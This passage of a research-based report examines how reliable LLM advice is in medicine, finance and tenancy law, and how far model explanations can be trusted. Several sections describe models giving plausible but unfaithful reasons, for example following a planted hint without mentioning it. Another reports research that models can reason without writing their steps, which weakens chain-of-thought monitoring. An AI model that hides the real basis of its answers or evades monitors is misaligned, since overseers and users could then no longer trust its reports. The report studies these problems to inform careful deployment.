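Asking one model the same question repeatedly would not reveal all the disagreement. When asked about discharge, GPT-4o recommended sending the patient home in every run, and GPT-o1 recommended another day in hospital in every run, so a doctor using only one of them would have seen perfect consistency. None of the systems' answers mentioned that the cases were uncertain.

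Five runs are too few to rank the systems reliably. A model that gave one recommendation 80% of the time would still give the same answer in all five runs in about a third of tests. The cases were also only a few lines long, and a fuller patient record might have made the answers more consistent.

Repeated answers may vary less where guidelines give clearer direction. *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models* reports a test of treatment decisions on real patient data in which GPT-4 and PaLM 2 recommended the same treatment for the same patient in all ten runs. Smaller models such as BioGPT tended to give contradictory answers, and every model's output included some fabricated information.

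### Medical ethics and psychiatric risk

Mitsuyama and colleagues tested newer models on ethical dilemmas, again without a reference answer. They sent 60 short cases to each model three times at temperature 0 and required a yes or no answer. GPT-5 gave the same answer in all three runs on 95% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 90% and DeepSeek-R1 on 85%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was stable on all 59 cases it answered and refused the other all three times.

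Llama-3-8B, a much smaller and older model, was also stable on every case. It approved the proposed action in only 16.7% of runs, compared with 38.9% to 44.4% for the others. A model that usually answers "no" will tend to be consistent even if its judgement is poor.

A model can also consistently take a position that most people reject. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked 12 models which of two patients should receive a kidney when one patient's behaviour might have contributed to the illness. People in an earlier study mostly chose the other patient, while the models tended to recommend deciding at random. Individual models often gave the same response in most of the ten sessions.

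Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, tested whether irrelevant facts change a patient's hospitalisation risk score. They created 50 fictional patients with 15 features each, including diagnosis, age and sleep. They added up to 50 facts with little or no medical relevance, such as eye colour, favourite season and whether the patient liked chocolate, in batches of five. Four models scored each version five times under each of four differently worded prompts, for a total of 44,000 runs.

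The researchers defined instability as the absolute difference between a patient's average score with and without the irrelevant facts. The first five facts caused the largest change. A prompt that demanded formal, causal logic generally made the scores less stable, and a prompt that asked for a clinical expert's judgement gave the most stable scores overall.

Part of that first jump may be ordinary repeat inconsistency. Two averages, each from five random runs, will rarely be identical, even if the extra facts have no effect. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 4 points, the averages would differ by about 2 points through chance alone. The baseline has zero instability by definition, so this random difference first appears when the first batch of facts is added. Running the original profile another five times would have shown how much of the jump was random.

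The test for whether instability rises steadily as facts are added largely avoids this problem because it leaves out the baseline. Instability rose significantly in 10 of the 16 model-prompt combinations at the 5% level, and in eight at the stricter threshold the researchers set to allow for multiple tests. GPT-4o mini was affected under all four prompts and Gemini 2.5 Flash under only one. Statistical significance does not establish whether the scores moved enough to change a decision about hospital admission.

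The models also listed how much each fact had contributed. In some responses, picking up litter lowered the risk by 0.1 and having a driving licence raised it by 0.5. Panda and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not confirm whether these stated contributions produced the scores.

### The same client on two different days

Researchers studying chatbots' financial advice can easily confuse several kinds of variation. *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* (Peat, 2026) describes a University of Georgia study that gave seven chatbots three fictional cases, changing only the person's race and gender. All seven recommended withdrawing 4% of retirement savings. Their recommendations for emergency savings differed, and ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger funds for women and African Americans. Peat doesn't mention repeated runs, so some of these differences could have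 arisen by chance.

*Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) separated repeat inconsistency from input instability by measuring both on the same clients. Financial advisers commonly ask how much risk a client is willing to take. The same households answered this question in the US Survey of Consumer Finances in 2007 and 2009, choosing from four options that ranged from no risk to substantial risk. In the 3,712 households where the same person replied both times, 41% chose a different answer in 2009.

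The researchers built profiles of 800 of these households, with their age, education, income, net worth and financial assets in 2007. For each profile, they asked seven models what percentage of the client's financial assets should be in stocks, once with the 2007 risk answer and once with the 2009 answer, with everything else unchanged. For the first 200 households, they also sent each prompt twice to measure repeat inconsistency.

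The table shows the average change in the recommended share of stocks, in percentage points:

| Model | Same prompt repeated | Second risk answer, all households | Only households whose answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.0 | 10.5 | 24.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.8 | 12.9 | 27.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.0 | 13.8 | 32.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.5 | 15.3 | 34.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.6 | 14.9 | 35.1 |
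| Grok 4.7 | 1.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 4.2 | 16.3 | 34.3 |

Repeating the prompt changed the advice by 0.6 to 4.2 points on average, while using the client's second answer changed it by 10.5 to 16.3 points. The overall average includes households whose answers stayed the same, which were the majority. For a client with $37,000 in financial assets, as in the study's sample prompt, a 35-point change would move about $13,000 into or out of stocks.

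Setting the temperature to 0 did not detectably change this swing. The swing also persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt in three ways, including one that told the model to act in the client's best interest. In a separate sample, 171 people rated their willingness to take risks twice, six months apart, and the change in rating alone moved the advice by 11.2 to 17.7 points.

Clients under 40 saw the largest changes, averaging 20.4 points, compared with 10.0 for those aged 60 or over. The younger clients changed their answers more often, and the models' output also changed more when they did. Poorer households saw larger changes too, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for age, income and education.

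### How far should the advice move?

Some change is reasonable when a client's attitude really has changed. To estimate how much was justified, Bakshi and colleagues used classical test theory, which treats an answer as the sum of a person's true attitude and random noise:

    x = t + e

Here x is the stated answer, t the true attitude and e the noise. The answer's reliability, ρ, is the share of the variation in x that comes from t. The researchers estimated ρ from the correlation between the 2007 and 2009 answers, which was 0.47. The other facts in the profile, such as age and wealth, predicted 21% of the variation in answers (R² = 0.21).

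The best estimate of the client's attitude lies between the answer that the facts predict, m, and the answer the client actually gives:

    estimate = m + λ(x − m)
    λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²) = (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.33

Suppose the four answers are numbered 1 to 4, the facts predict a 2 and the client answers 3. The estimated attitude is 2.33. An answer of 2 would have given an estimate of 2, so changing the answer by one level should move the estimate by only a third of a level.

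The researchers also needed to know how much weight each model would give a client's true attitude to risk. They approximated this by telling the models that answers to the risk question were "very reliable". Five models reacted to the risk answer almost as strongly without this note as with it. Claude Haiku 5.5's reaction without the note was 89% as strong and Claude Sonnet 5.5's was 77%, when in theory both should have been 33%. By this benchmark, the models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as the answer's reliability justified.

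The benchmark depends on five assumptions:

- The answer is the client's attitude plus noise, and the noise is unrelated to the attitude.
- The noise is also unrelated to the other facts in the profile.
- The model's advice changes in a straight line with the answer and the facts.
- The correlation between the two answers measures the answer's reliability.
- A model that is told the answer is very reliable responds as it would to the client's true attitude.

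The last two are the most doubtful. The 2008 financial crisis fell between the two interviews, so some people probably changed their attitude, and the answer may be more reliable than the correlation suggests. With a reliability of 0.57, the figure from the six-month sample, the advice moved 1.8 to 2.4 times as much as the benchmark. With a reliability of 0.8, higher than the researchers had seen for any single question of this kind, the advice from six models still moved 1.3 to 1.5 times as much. The advice from Claude Sonnet 5.5 was then statistically compatible with the benchmark.

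As for the fifth assumption, a model might ignore the note or read it as an instruction to give the answer extra weight. The estimate would overstate the excess if the model was already discounting the answer under both prompts, and understate it if the note made the model rely more on the answer. The measured swings of 10.5 to 16.3 points do not depend on any of these assumptions. Neither the swings nor the benchmark shows which allocation would have been best for the client.

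### Attempts to steady the advice

Bakshi and colleagues tried three ways of reducing the swing. They compared it with the spread, which is how much the advice differs from one client to another. They needed both measures because a system that recommended 40% stocks to everyone would have no swing but would ignore the differences between clients.

The easiest remedy was to add a line to the prompt warning that answers to the risk question were not very reliable and that about four in ten people later give a different answer. This reduced the swing by 4.0 to 8.7 points for six models and by 1.4 points for GPT-6.1 Sol. However, the models also gave more weight to age and moved their recommendations towards a middling allocation. On average, they advised clients who had said they would take no financial risk to hold 22% in stocks, up from 4%.

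This may be a useful correction if the client ticked the wrong box, but if they meant it, the system has overridden an explicit preference. Age and wealth affect how much risk a person can bear, but how much they are willing to take is up to them, and a single answer cannot show whether the client made a mistake.

The researchers also tried adding the client's answers to three questions about specific investments, using the six-month sample. The swing fell by 1.5 to 5.4 points for six models, but the spread fell by about as much, so for most models the advice was no more stable relative to the differences between clients. The average recommended share of stocks also fell by 5.8 to 12.1 points. The three questions were about different products, so a questionnaire that measures the same attitude several times might still help.

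Asking the client about the change worked much better. In a scripted test with 200 of the households, the model received the client's previous answer and a new one that was one level away. The client said the new answer was a mistake in one version, confirmed that the change was deliberate in another, and repeated the old answer in a third. The researchers fixed the prompts and the analysis before collecting the results.

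| | Change in advice after a mistaken answer | Change in advice after a deliberate change |
|---|---|---|
| Advice given at once | 33.5 points | 33.2 points |
| With the warning about noise | 17.8 points | 17.5 points |
| After the clarifying question | 1.9 points | 36.8 points |

The warning reduced both the unwanted swing and the response to a deliberate change by about half, because the model could not distinguish a mistake from a real change. The clarifying question removed nearly all of the unwanted swing and kept the response to a deliberate change. Putting the same question and reply into a single prompt worked almost as well, so the benefit came from the information rather than the conversation.

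As a side effect, one model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, recommended 2.8 points less in stocks to clients whose answer had not changed. This figure was too uncertain to pass the researchers' 3-point test.

These are best-case results because the researchers supplied the question and wrote clear replies. In practice, a client may be unsure why the answer changed, and the system may not ask. The study also did not establish which of the changes between 2007 and 2009 were mistakes.

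The main audit and its checks cost about $98 in model fees, and the clarification test about $64. A deployer with returning clients could cheaply run a similar audit on its own system. The usual test uses fictional clients whose answers never change, so it would miss the problem.

### Older and newer models

Repeat inconsistency appears to have shrunk, at least for short, structured answers. In early 2025, half of the combinations in the inpatient study produced more than one recommendation in five runs. By October 2026, repeating a financial prompt changed the recommended share of stocks by only a few percentage points. But the inpatient study asked for a judgement on a difficult medical case, while the financial study asked for a single number from a well-defined profile, so the difference cannot be attributed to the models alone. Measuring progress directly would require rerunning the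 inpatient cases on current models.

Contradictions still appeared in longer answers in 2026, as the HTTPS example shows. The low consistency figures for complex legal analysis come from 2024 and 2025 models, and the results for financial allocations are weak evidence of how a newer model would perform on a legal memo.

Models' answers still depend on the form of the question. *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* reports results from 25,920 calls to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Models asked to choose between two gambles often preferred the one with a good chance of a modest payoff, but when asked in a separate session to price each gamble, they often put a higher price on the riskier one. Psychologists found the same reversal in people in the 1970s. The models did this even at their highest reasoning settings, so a client who asks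 which of two investments to pick may get a different answer from one who asks what each is worth.

Input instability remains large in the newest models tested. There are no comparable measurements for older models, so it is unclear whether it has grown or shrunk. Of the models tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash had the smallest change when the prompt was repeated (0.6 points) but the largest when a client's risk answer changed (35.1 points).

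## What can be known about why a model gave an answer

Measuring how often advice changes does not show what caused a particular answer. Suppose a tenant gets an answer from a model that an eviction notice is invalid. If the tenant asks why, the model will generate reasons. If the model has a reasoning step, it will also have produced some written working before the answer. Anyone who has the model's weights can study the calculation itself. People call all three explanations, but they support different conclusions.

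An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that actually produced the answer, and plausible if it sounds convincing. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) points out that a model generates its explanation the same way it generates its answer, without a separate record of how it produced that answer. Developers train models to write coherent, helpful text, so the explanation will usually be plausible whether or not it is faithful.

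### How to test an explanation

Researchers test faithfulness by changing a factor and checking whether the answer and the explanation both follow. In the tenant's case, a tester could change the notice period from six weeks to ten, which would meet the two-month requirement and make the notice valid:

| | Explanation cites the notice period | Explanation leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changes | Evidence of a faithful explanation | The explanation omitted a real cause |
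| Answer stays the same | The notice period may have played no part | No sign of a problem |

Two runs of the invented system Birch disagree 32% of the time even on the same prompt, so comparing one run of each version of a prompt proves little. The tester would need to run each version many times. If the share of "invalid" answers fell from 80% to 10% when the notice period was changed to ten weeks, the notice period clearly mattered.

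An answer that stays the same when a fact is changed is also hard to interpret. If a landlord gave six weeks' notice by telephone, the notice is invalid both because it was too short and because it was not in writing. Correcting only one of these faults should leave the answer unchanged, even though both are good reasons for it and both may have influenced the model.

### The reasons a model states

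*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested the reasons six models, including GPT-4o mini and Google's medical model MedGemma, gave for their answers to 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For each question, the model gave an answer and listed the clinical concepts behind it. The researchers then deleted one concept at a time from the question and asked again. Only 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when deleted.

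One question described a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. Deleting the heart defect changed GPT-4o mini's answer, while deleting the facial features did not. The model had also cited DiGeorge syndrome, and the answer changed when the researchers deleted that too. But the syndrome was the model's own diagnosis and does not appear in the paper's summary of the case, so the deletion may have removed nothing and the answer may have changed by chance.

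On this test, 21.2% of the concepts cited in correct answers mattered, compared with 39.8% in incorrect answers. More consistent answers also did worse, with a correlation of −0.47. Bolla and colleagues suggest that a model that always gives the same answer may be relying on a stable shortcut.

The test could produce this pattern even if the model took no shortcut. Several findings often support a correct answer to an easy question, so the answer stays the same when one is deleted. An inconsistent answer will sometimes change by chance after a deletion, so a model could look faithful because its answers vary. Asking the unaltered question again would show how many changes were random. Herrewijnen and colleagues raise a related objection to deletion tests, that a model may use its general knowledge to fill in what was deleted. The 23.3% figure could therefore be too low or too high.

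Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more favourable result by testing whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do next. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to make binary judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Five other models then predicted the first model's answer about a similar patient, once without its explanation and once with it. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

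    gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain would be 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model. A model's own explanations also helped 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more than explanations by models from other families, such as GPT-5 or Gemma 3, that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations therefore carried some information about that model beyond what any sensible explanation would offer.

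However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men, contradicting that principle. The average gain was 6.0% on such dilemmas, compared with 42.8% on predicting diabetes, so stated reasons may be least informative where advice involves a value judgement.

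Prompting can make explanations more convincing without making them more faithful. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own decision about it would change. Larger models did this better. Guiding the models with rationales made the edits smaller and closer to human reasoning, but less likely to change the decision. A deployer that adjusts its prompt until the explanations read well could make them less reliable.

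### Reasoning written before the answer

Reasoning that a model writes before answering is more likely to have influenced the answer than an explanation written afterward, because each token the model generates depends on the text before it. But the model may give the same answer whatever the reasoning contains.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, put 100 medical exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked for step-by-step reasoning. They then blanked out the material in the question that corresponded to each step, one step at a time, and asked again. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps.

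Afolabi and colleagues also found that removing a step corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right ones wrong, which they see as a sign that the reasoning often did not determine the answer. This is weak evidence, because the difference was statistically significant only for ChatGPT-5, which got 92 of the 100 questions right, so its correction rate rests on eight questions. Average accuracy still fell by one to five points when the researchers removed steps. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes the experiment as workshop-scale and limited to multiple-choice questions.

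In a second experiment, which is easier to interpret, the researchers added a hint that named a wrong option as the correct answer. Claude chose that option 80% of the time, ChatGPT 74% and Gemini 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, while the other models' almost never did. Similarly, if a tenant writes "my landlord's solicitor says the notice is valid", a model might agree because of that remark but give only legal reasons in its explanation.

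Written reasoning is also becoming weaker evidence as models improve. In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warned that this evidence might be fragile, partly because training that rewards only the final result does little to keep a model's reasoning readable. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* offered some reassurance, finding that models had little control over what their written reasoning contained.

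By the end of the year the outlook was worse. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that stronger base models are better at reasoning without writing it down, and that some later training can increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute anticipated. In September, The Stack quoted the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan,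 as saying that GPT-6 Astra could solve significantly harder problems than its predecessors without showing its reasoning.

This research is mainly about catching AI agents that misbehave, but it also matters for advice. If a model can reach a conclusion without writing the steps, a reader cannot assume that the steps it does write produced the conclusion. Working out that six weeks is less than two months takes very little reasoning, so a capable model can probably do it without writing any steps.

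The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that encourages a model to put as much information as possible about its eventual output into its reasoning. After this training, monitors that read the reasoning predicted the model's behaviour better. A deployer that rents a model cannot retrain it this way and depends on the developer to do so.

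### Inside the model: medical triage

Medical triage is an example of what researchers can learn from a model's internal calculation. Mount Sinai's test required ChatGPT Health to choose a letter from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department). The tool rated more than half of the emergencies as less urgent than they were, sometimes after describing the danger correctly.

The answer format can greatly affect a model's advice. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave five other models an asthma emergency, testing each model 25 times with lettered options and 25 times in free text. When they had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care four times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never did, but both recommended it all 25 times in free text. Two Claude models recommended it every time in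 both formats. The advantage of free text did not hold generally. On patient-style versions of Mount Sinai's 60 cases, six models scored lower in free text (78.7%) than with a letter (84.4%), partly because assessors had to reduce conditional advice to one of the four letters.

These results don't show whether the format affects how a model reads the case or how it selects the answer. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) investigated this inside three small open-weight models, giving each the same 60 cases twice, once with instructions to choose a letter and once without.

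A model represents each token as a list of numbers, 2,560 in the smallest model tested. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks each list into a small number of active "features". The text that activates a feature suggests what that feature represents. In each layer they examined, the researchers picked three features that responded to medical text.

These medical features were active while the models read the patient's description, whichever format followed. When the model selected a letter, all of them were inactive in all 60 cases. The researchers also estimated each feature's direct effect on the choice of letter. In the two Gemma models, features that had been most active on the multiple-choice instructions accounted for more than 91% of the total estimated effect.

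It would be easy to conclude that the models ignored the symptoms when they chose a letter, but the evidence doesn't show this. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read one fact from the model's internal numbers, to identify the emergencies. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random emergency above a random non-emergency, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe scores below are for the multiple-choice format:

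| Model | Accuracy with a letter | Accuracy in free text | Probe score, reading the case | Probe score, selecting the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.0% | 71.7% | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81.7% | 71.7% | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0% | 68.3% | 1.00 | 0.53 |

The Gemma models still carried much information about urgency when they selected the letter, though not in the three medical features. The probe could no longer detect this information in Qwen. Yet Qwen was more accurate than Gemma 3 4B when answering with a letter, so a weak signal at that point did not necessarily mean worse advice.

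The study shows where the medical signals fade, but not that their fading causes errors. When the researchers altered features linked to the format in Gemma 3 4B, at most two of the 60 answers changed. Shuffling the letters assigned to the options had a much larger effect and required no access to the model's internals. It raised the same model's accuracy from 55.0% to 69.8%, close to its free-text score, so much of the model's difficulty came from the original order of the options.

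Even a strong internal signal may be of little use for correcting a model's mistakes. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 400 cases, 144 of them hazardous, to Qwen 2.5 7B. The model flagged 65 (45%) of the hazards, while a probe of its internal numbers scored 0.98. The researchers then tried to correct the misses by changing those numbers. Their most successful method fixed 19 of the 79 missed hazards but spoiled 4 of the 65 correct detections. Changing sparse-autoencoder features had no effect on any case.

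The probe's score probably overstates how well the model had identified danger. Doctors wrote 200 of the cases, and 132 of those were hazardous. The other 200 were real patient messages, and only 12 of those were hazardous. A probe that detected only which set a case came from would score about 0.83.

### Should opacity bar deployment?

Two papers from 2019, before general-purpose chatbots were in wide use, set out opposing positions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that an explanation added to an opaque model must sometimes be wrong, because one that matched the model in every case could replace it. She also argued that simple models are often as accurate when the data consist of meaningful, structured facts. One rule she proposed would forbid opaque models for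 certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine already relies on treatments nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers still can't fully explain how lithium affects mood. Theories about why a treatment works are often incomplete or mistaken, so London put more weight on carefully testing how well a system performs in a specific use.

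Rudin's rule would easily settle which kind of system to use for some advice questions. Checking whether a notice gives two months only requires comparing dates, which a fixed rule can do as well as any language model. For a tenant with an unusual lease, rent arrears and a broken boiler, there may be no interpretable system that performs as well as a language model, in which case Rudin's rule would allow the opaque model. A deployer could also combine the two, using a language model to extract the dates from the tenant's account and a fixed rule to compare them. The tenant could check the dates before relying on the result.

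A model that is only partly interpretable may not offer the same benefit. Basu and colleagues also tested Steerling-8B, a language model that routes its calculation through thousands of named medical concepts, which a user can inspect and adjust. Adjusting the concepts linked to danger corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but undid 25 of 47 correct detections. Adjusting randomly chosen concepts worked about as well.

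London's comparison with drugs depends on testing the product people will use. A lithium tablet should have the same composition next year, but a developer may change or replace its model within months. Assessors can allow for random variation by running each case many times, much as a drug trial allows for differences between patients, but their results don't show how a later version will perform. Drug trials also measure what happens to patients, while most of the tests described here compare answers with an answer key, so the evidence for a chatbot that passes a licensing exam is much weaker than the evidence for lithium.

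How much the missing explanation matters also depends on what the user needs it for. Patients can consent to lithium without knowing how it works if they understand its benefits, risks and alternatives. A tenant can decide whether to contest a notice if the answer cites the two-month rule and the date of the letter. An adviser can check the rule and the date, which justify the advice even if something else caused the model to give it. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend treating a model's stated reasons as arguments for a person to evaluate. They also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, but this seems too strict when the user can verify the stated reason independently.

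Someone who objects that the system has a fact wrong needs to know whether correcting it would change the advice. They can find out by correcting the fact and asking again, preferably several times.

An appeal requires more, because the person appealing needs to know what the model actually reacted to. Suppose an official relies on a model to refuse a disability benefit, and the stated reason is that the claimant can walk 200 metres. If the model was actually reacting to the claimant's part-time job, the claimant could gather medical evidence about walking, win that point and be refused again. Only a faithful explanation would tell the claimant what to contest, whether or not the law entitles them to one. Explanations that are informative on average do not help a claimant who receives one of the 5% to 15% that are highly misleading.

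Even a faithful explanation of one answer may not hold when the model is asked the same question again. When Bolla and colleagues repeated a question, the lists of cited concepts overlapped by 3% to 14% on average, depending on the model. For example, two lists of five concepts that share one overlap by 11%, because one of the nine different concepts appears in both. Some of the difference may come from wording, since "heart defect" and "cardiac anomaly" could count as separate concepts.

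Mayne and colleagues estimated how much random variation in a model's answers makes its explanations less useful for prediction. For Qwen3-32B, even knowing the model's most likely answer to every question would have produced a gain of only 77.8%. Its explanations produced a gain of 35.6%, so most of the shortfall from 100% had causes other than random variation.

An explanation of one run also doesn't show how often the model would give the same answer. Birch's explanation that it classified the notice as invalid because of the six weeks could be faithful, even if Birch classifies the same notice as valid in one run out of five.

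## How an organisation weighs the risk against the alternatives

An organisation that cannot explain every answer can still estimate how much harm the answers would do, and compare it with the harm from the alternatives. For each option, the expected harm is:

    expected harm = (N × e × a × h) + (U × c)

N is the number of people who get advice, e is the chance that the advice is seriously wrong, a is the chance that someone acts on the wrong advice, and h is the average harm when they do. U is the number of people who want advice but get none, and c is the average harm from going without.

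### A worked example

Suppose 100,000 people a year ask a charity for debt advice. A language model could answer all of them, but 2,000 of its answers (2%) would contain serious errors. If a qualified person checked every answer and caught 70% of those errors, 600 would remain. The charity's human advisers make serious errors in 3% of cases and have time for only 40,000 people. Assume that people act on half of the serious errors, whether the model or an adviser made them, and lose £2,000 each time.

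| | Unreviewed tool | Tool with review | Human advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People advised | 100,000 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Serious errors | 2,000 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Errors acted on | 1,000 | 300 | 600 |
| Harm from bad advice | £2.0m | £0.6m | £1.2m |
| People with no advice | 0 | 0 | 60,000 |

The tool with review does the least harm. Whether the unreviewed tool or the advisers rank second depends on c, the average cost to a person of going without advice. Bad advice from the unreviewed tool costs £0.8 million more than bad advice from the advisers, or about £13 for each of the 60,000 people the advisers cannot see. The unreviewed tool therefore does less harm than the advisers if c is more than about £13.

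That threshold moves when a single assumption changes. The next table gives the value of c above which each version of the tool does less harm than the advisers:

| Changed assumption | Unreviewed tool | Tool with review |
|---|---|---|
| None | £13 | £0 |
| Advisers make serious errors in 1% of cases | £27 | £3 |
| People act on 90% of the tool's errors | £40 | £0 |
| Each of the tool's errors costs £6,000 | £80 | £10 |

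The tool's errors could well be more harmful than an adviser's. An adviser who is unsure about bankruptcy may refer the client to a specialist, while the tool may answer anyway. Most tests of language models measure how often the models make errors but not how much harm each error does, so an organisation cannot choose between the tool and an adviser on test results alone.

Review also depends on having enough reviewers. If the charity's own advisers checked the tool's answers, each check could take at most 40% of the time they need to advise someone. If checks took longer, some people would still go without advice. The advisers would also have to catch more than 40% of the tool's errors for fewer errors to remain than they now make in their own advice.

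There is little evidence on how often people act on a chatbot's advice. Advanced Television's *Research* (2026) reports a survey by Uswitch, a price-comparison company, in which 43% of UK adults had asked a chatbot for personal advice and 18% had acted on such advice without a second opinion. This suggests that roughly two in five of those who asked have acted without a second opinion at least once. The survey does not measure the share of answers that people act on, which an organisation could estimate better by contacting a sample of its own users.

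### Choosing the comparator

In the example, the 60,000 people are assumed to get no advice, but some would ask a general chatbot. If all 60,000 did, and it made serious errors in 5% of answers, c would be £50 on the same assumptions about action and loss. ODI, a British data institute, found that general chatbots were mostly accurate on government questions but that all the models it tested had a "long tail" of much worse answers. Accuracy fell when its researchers made the models answer more briefly.

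Ministers compared GOV.UK Chat with telephone helplines. *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, the launch announcement, says that some government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day and cites research suggesting that the assistant could answer up to half of callers' questions. Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government, told The Times that the assistant was "much more accurate than the human context".

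In Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation*, the advisory firm Bearing & Course objects that Murray compared a chatbot's answer with a person's answer, when he should have compared two services. A call handler can ask for missing facts, look up the caller's records or pass the case to a specialist. The objection is sound, but a fair comparison would also count the callers who give up while on hold.

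A randomised trial can measure the difference between two services without estimating each term in the formula. The Centre for Homelessness Impact is running one on a housing-advice chatbot for people who often struggle to get advice. The trial will test whether access to the chatbot reduces the number of people to whom councils owe a legal duty because of homelessness. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025) recommends planning the evaluation as early as possible. Once an organisation has given everyone the tool, it has no group without access to compare them with.

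Sometimes an organisation closes the human service against which it would judge the AI. The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) ran a helpline that nearly 70,000 people used in the year before it closed, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. In March 2023, NEDA's chief executive told the helpline's volunteers that the charity would switch to Tessa, a chatbot. She later described the closure and the chatbot as separate decisions.

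Researchers built and studied the chatbot Tessa as a program with prewritten replies. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes a rule-based program of this kind for women at risk of an eating disorder. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because it also included a proprietary AI algorithm.

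Cass, the company that operated Tessa, added a feature in 2022 that could generate new answers. The research on prewritten replies had not tested whether generated ones were safe. NEDA says Cass never told it about the change, while Cass says the contract covered it. In May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had once had an eating disorder, asked Tessa for help, and it advised her to cut 500 to 1,000 calories a day. NEDA withdrew the chatbot less than 24 hours after she sent screenshots, as Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) recounts. NEDA still offered a screening tool and a list of resources, but people who would have phoned the helpline could no longer use either the helpline or Tessa.

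### What an average hides

The 2,000 errors in the worked example could be 2,000 unrelated mistakes or one mistake repeated 2,000 times. If the errors are unrelated, the yearly total will almost always fall between 1,850 and 2,150. Suppose instead that clients ask about 20 topics equally often, and the model has a 2% chance of getting each topic wrong for everyone who asks. The expected number of errors is still 2,000, but there is a 67% chance of no errors and a 33% chance of at least 5,000.

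Human advisers can share an error too, for instance if they all trained from the same faulty manual, but one model can spread a mistake further across organisations. GOV.UK Chat runs on Anthropic's Claude, and so did Caddy, an assistant for Citizens Advice staff, according to SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025). Both also draw on GOV.UK guidance. Someone who doubts an answer from GOV.UK Chat and phones Citizens Advice could therefore get the same mistake twice, unless the adviser or a supervisor spots it. But once anyone notices a shared error, the deployer can correct it for every user at once.

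Errors may also fall mainly on one group. An overall rate of 2% could mean 1% for nine-tenths of users and 11% for the rest. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes a possible case in MyCity, a chatbot for business owners that the city later extended to other services. It gave no useful answer to a question about a summer camp for a "kid 5 year old" but a detailed one about a "5 year old kid". The report warns that such failures may most affect people with learning disabilities or limited English. The warning is reasonable, but the example is weak evidence for it because the word order may not have caused the difference. The chatbot also gave different answers when the auditors repeated a question word for word.

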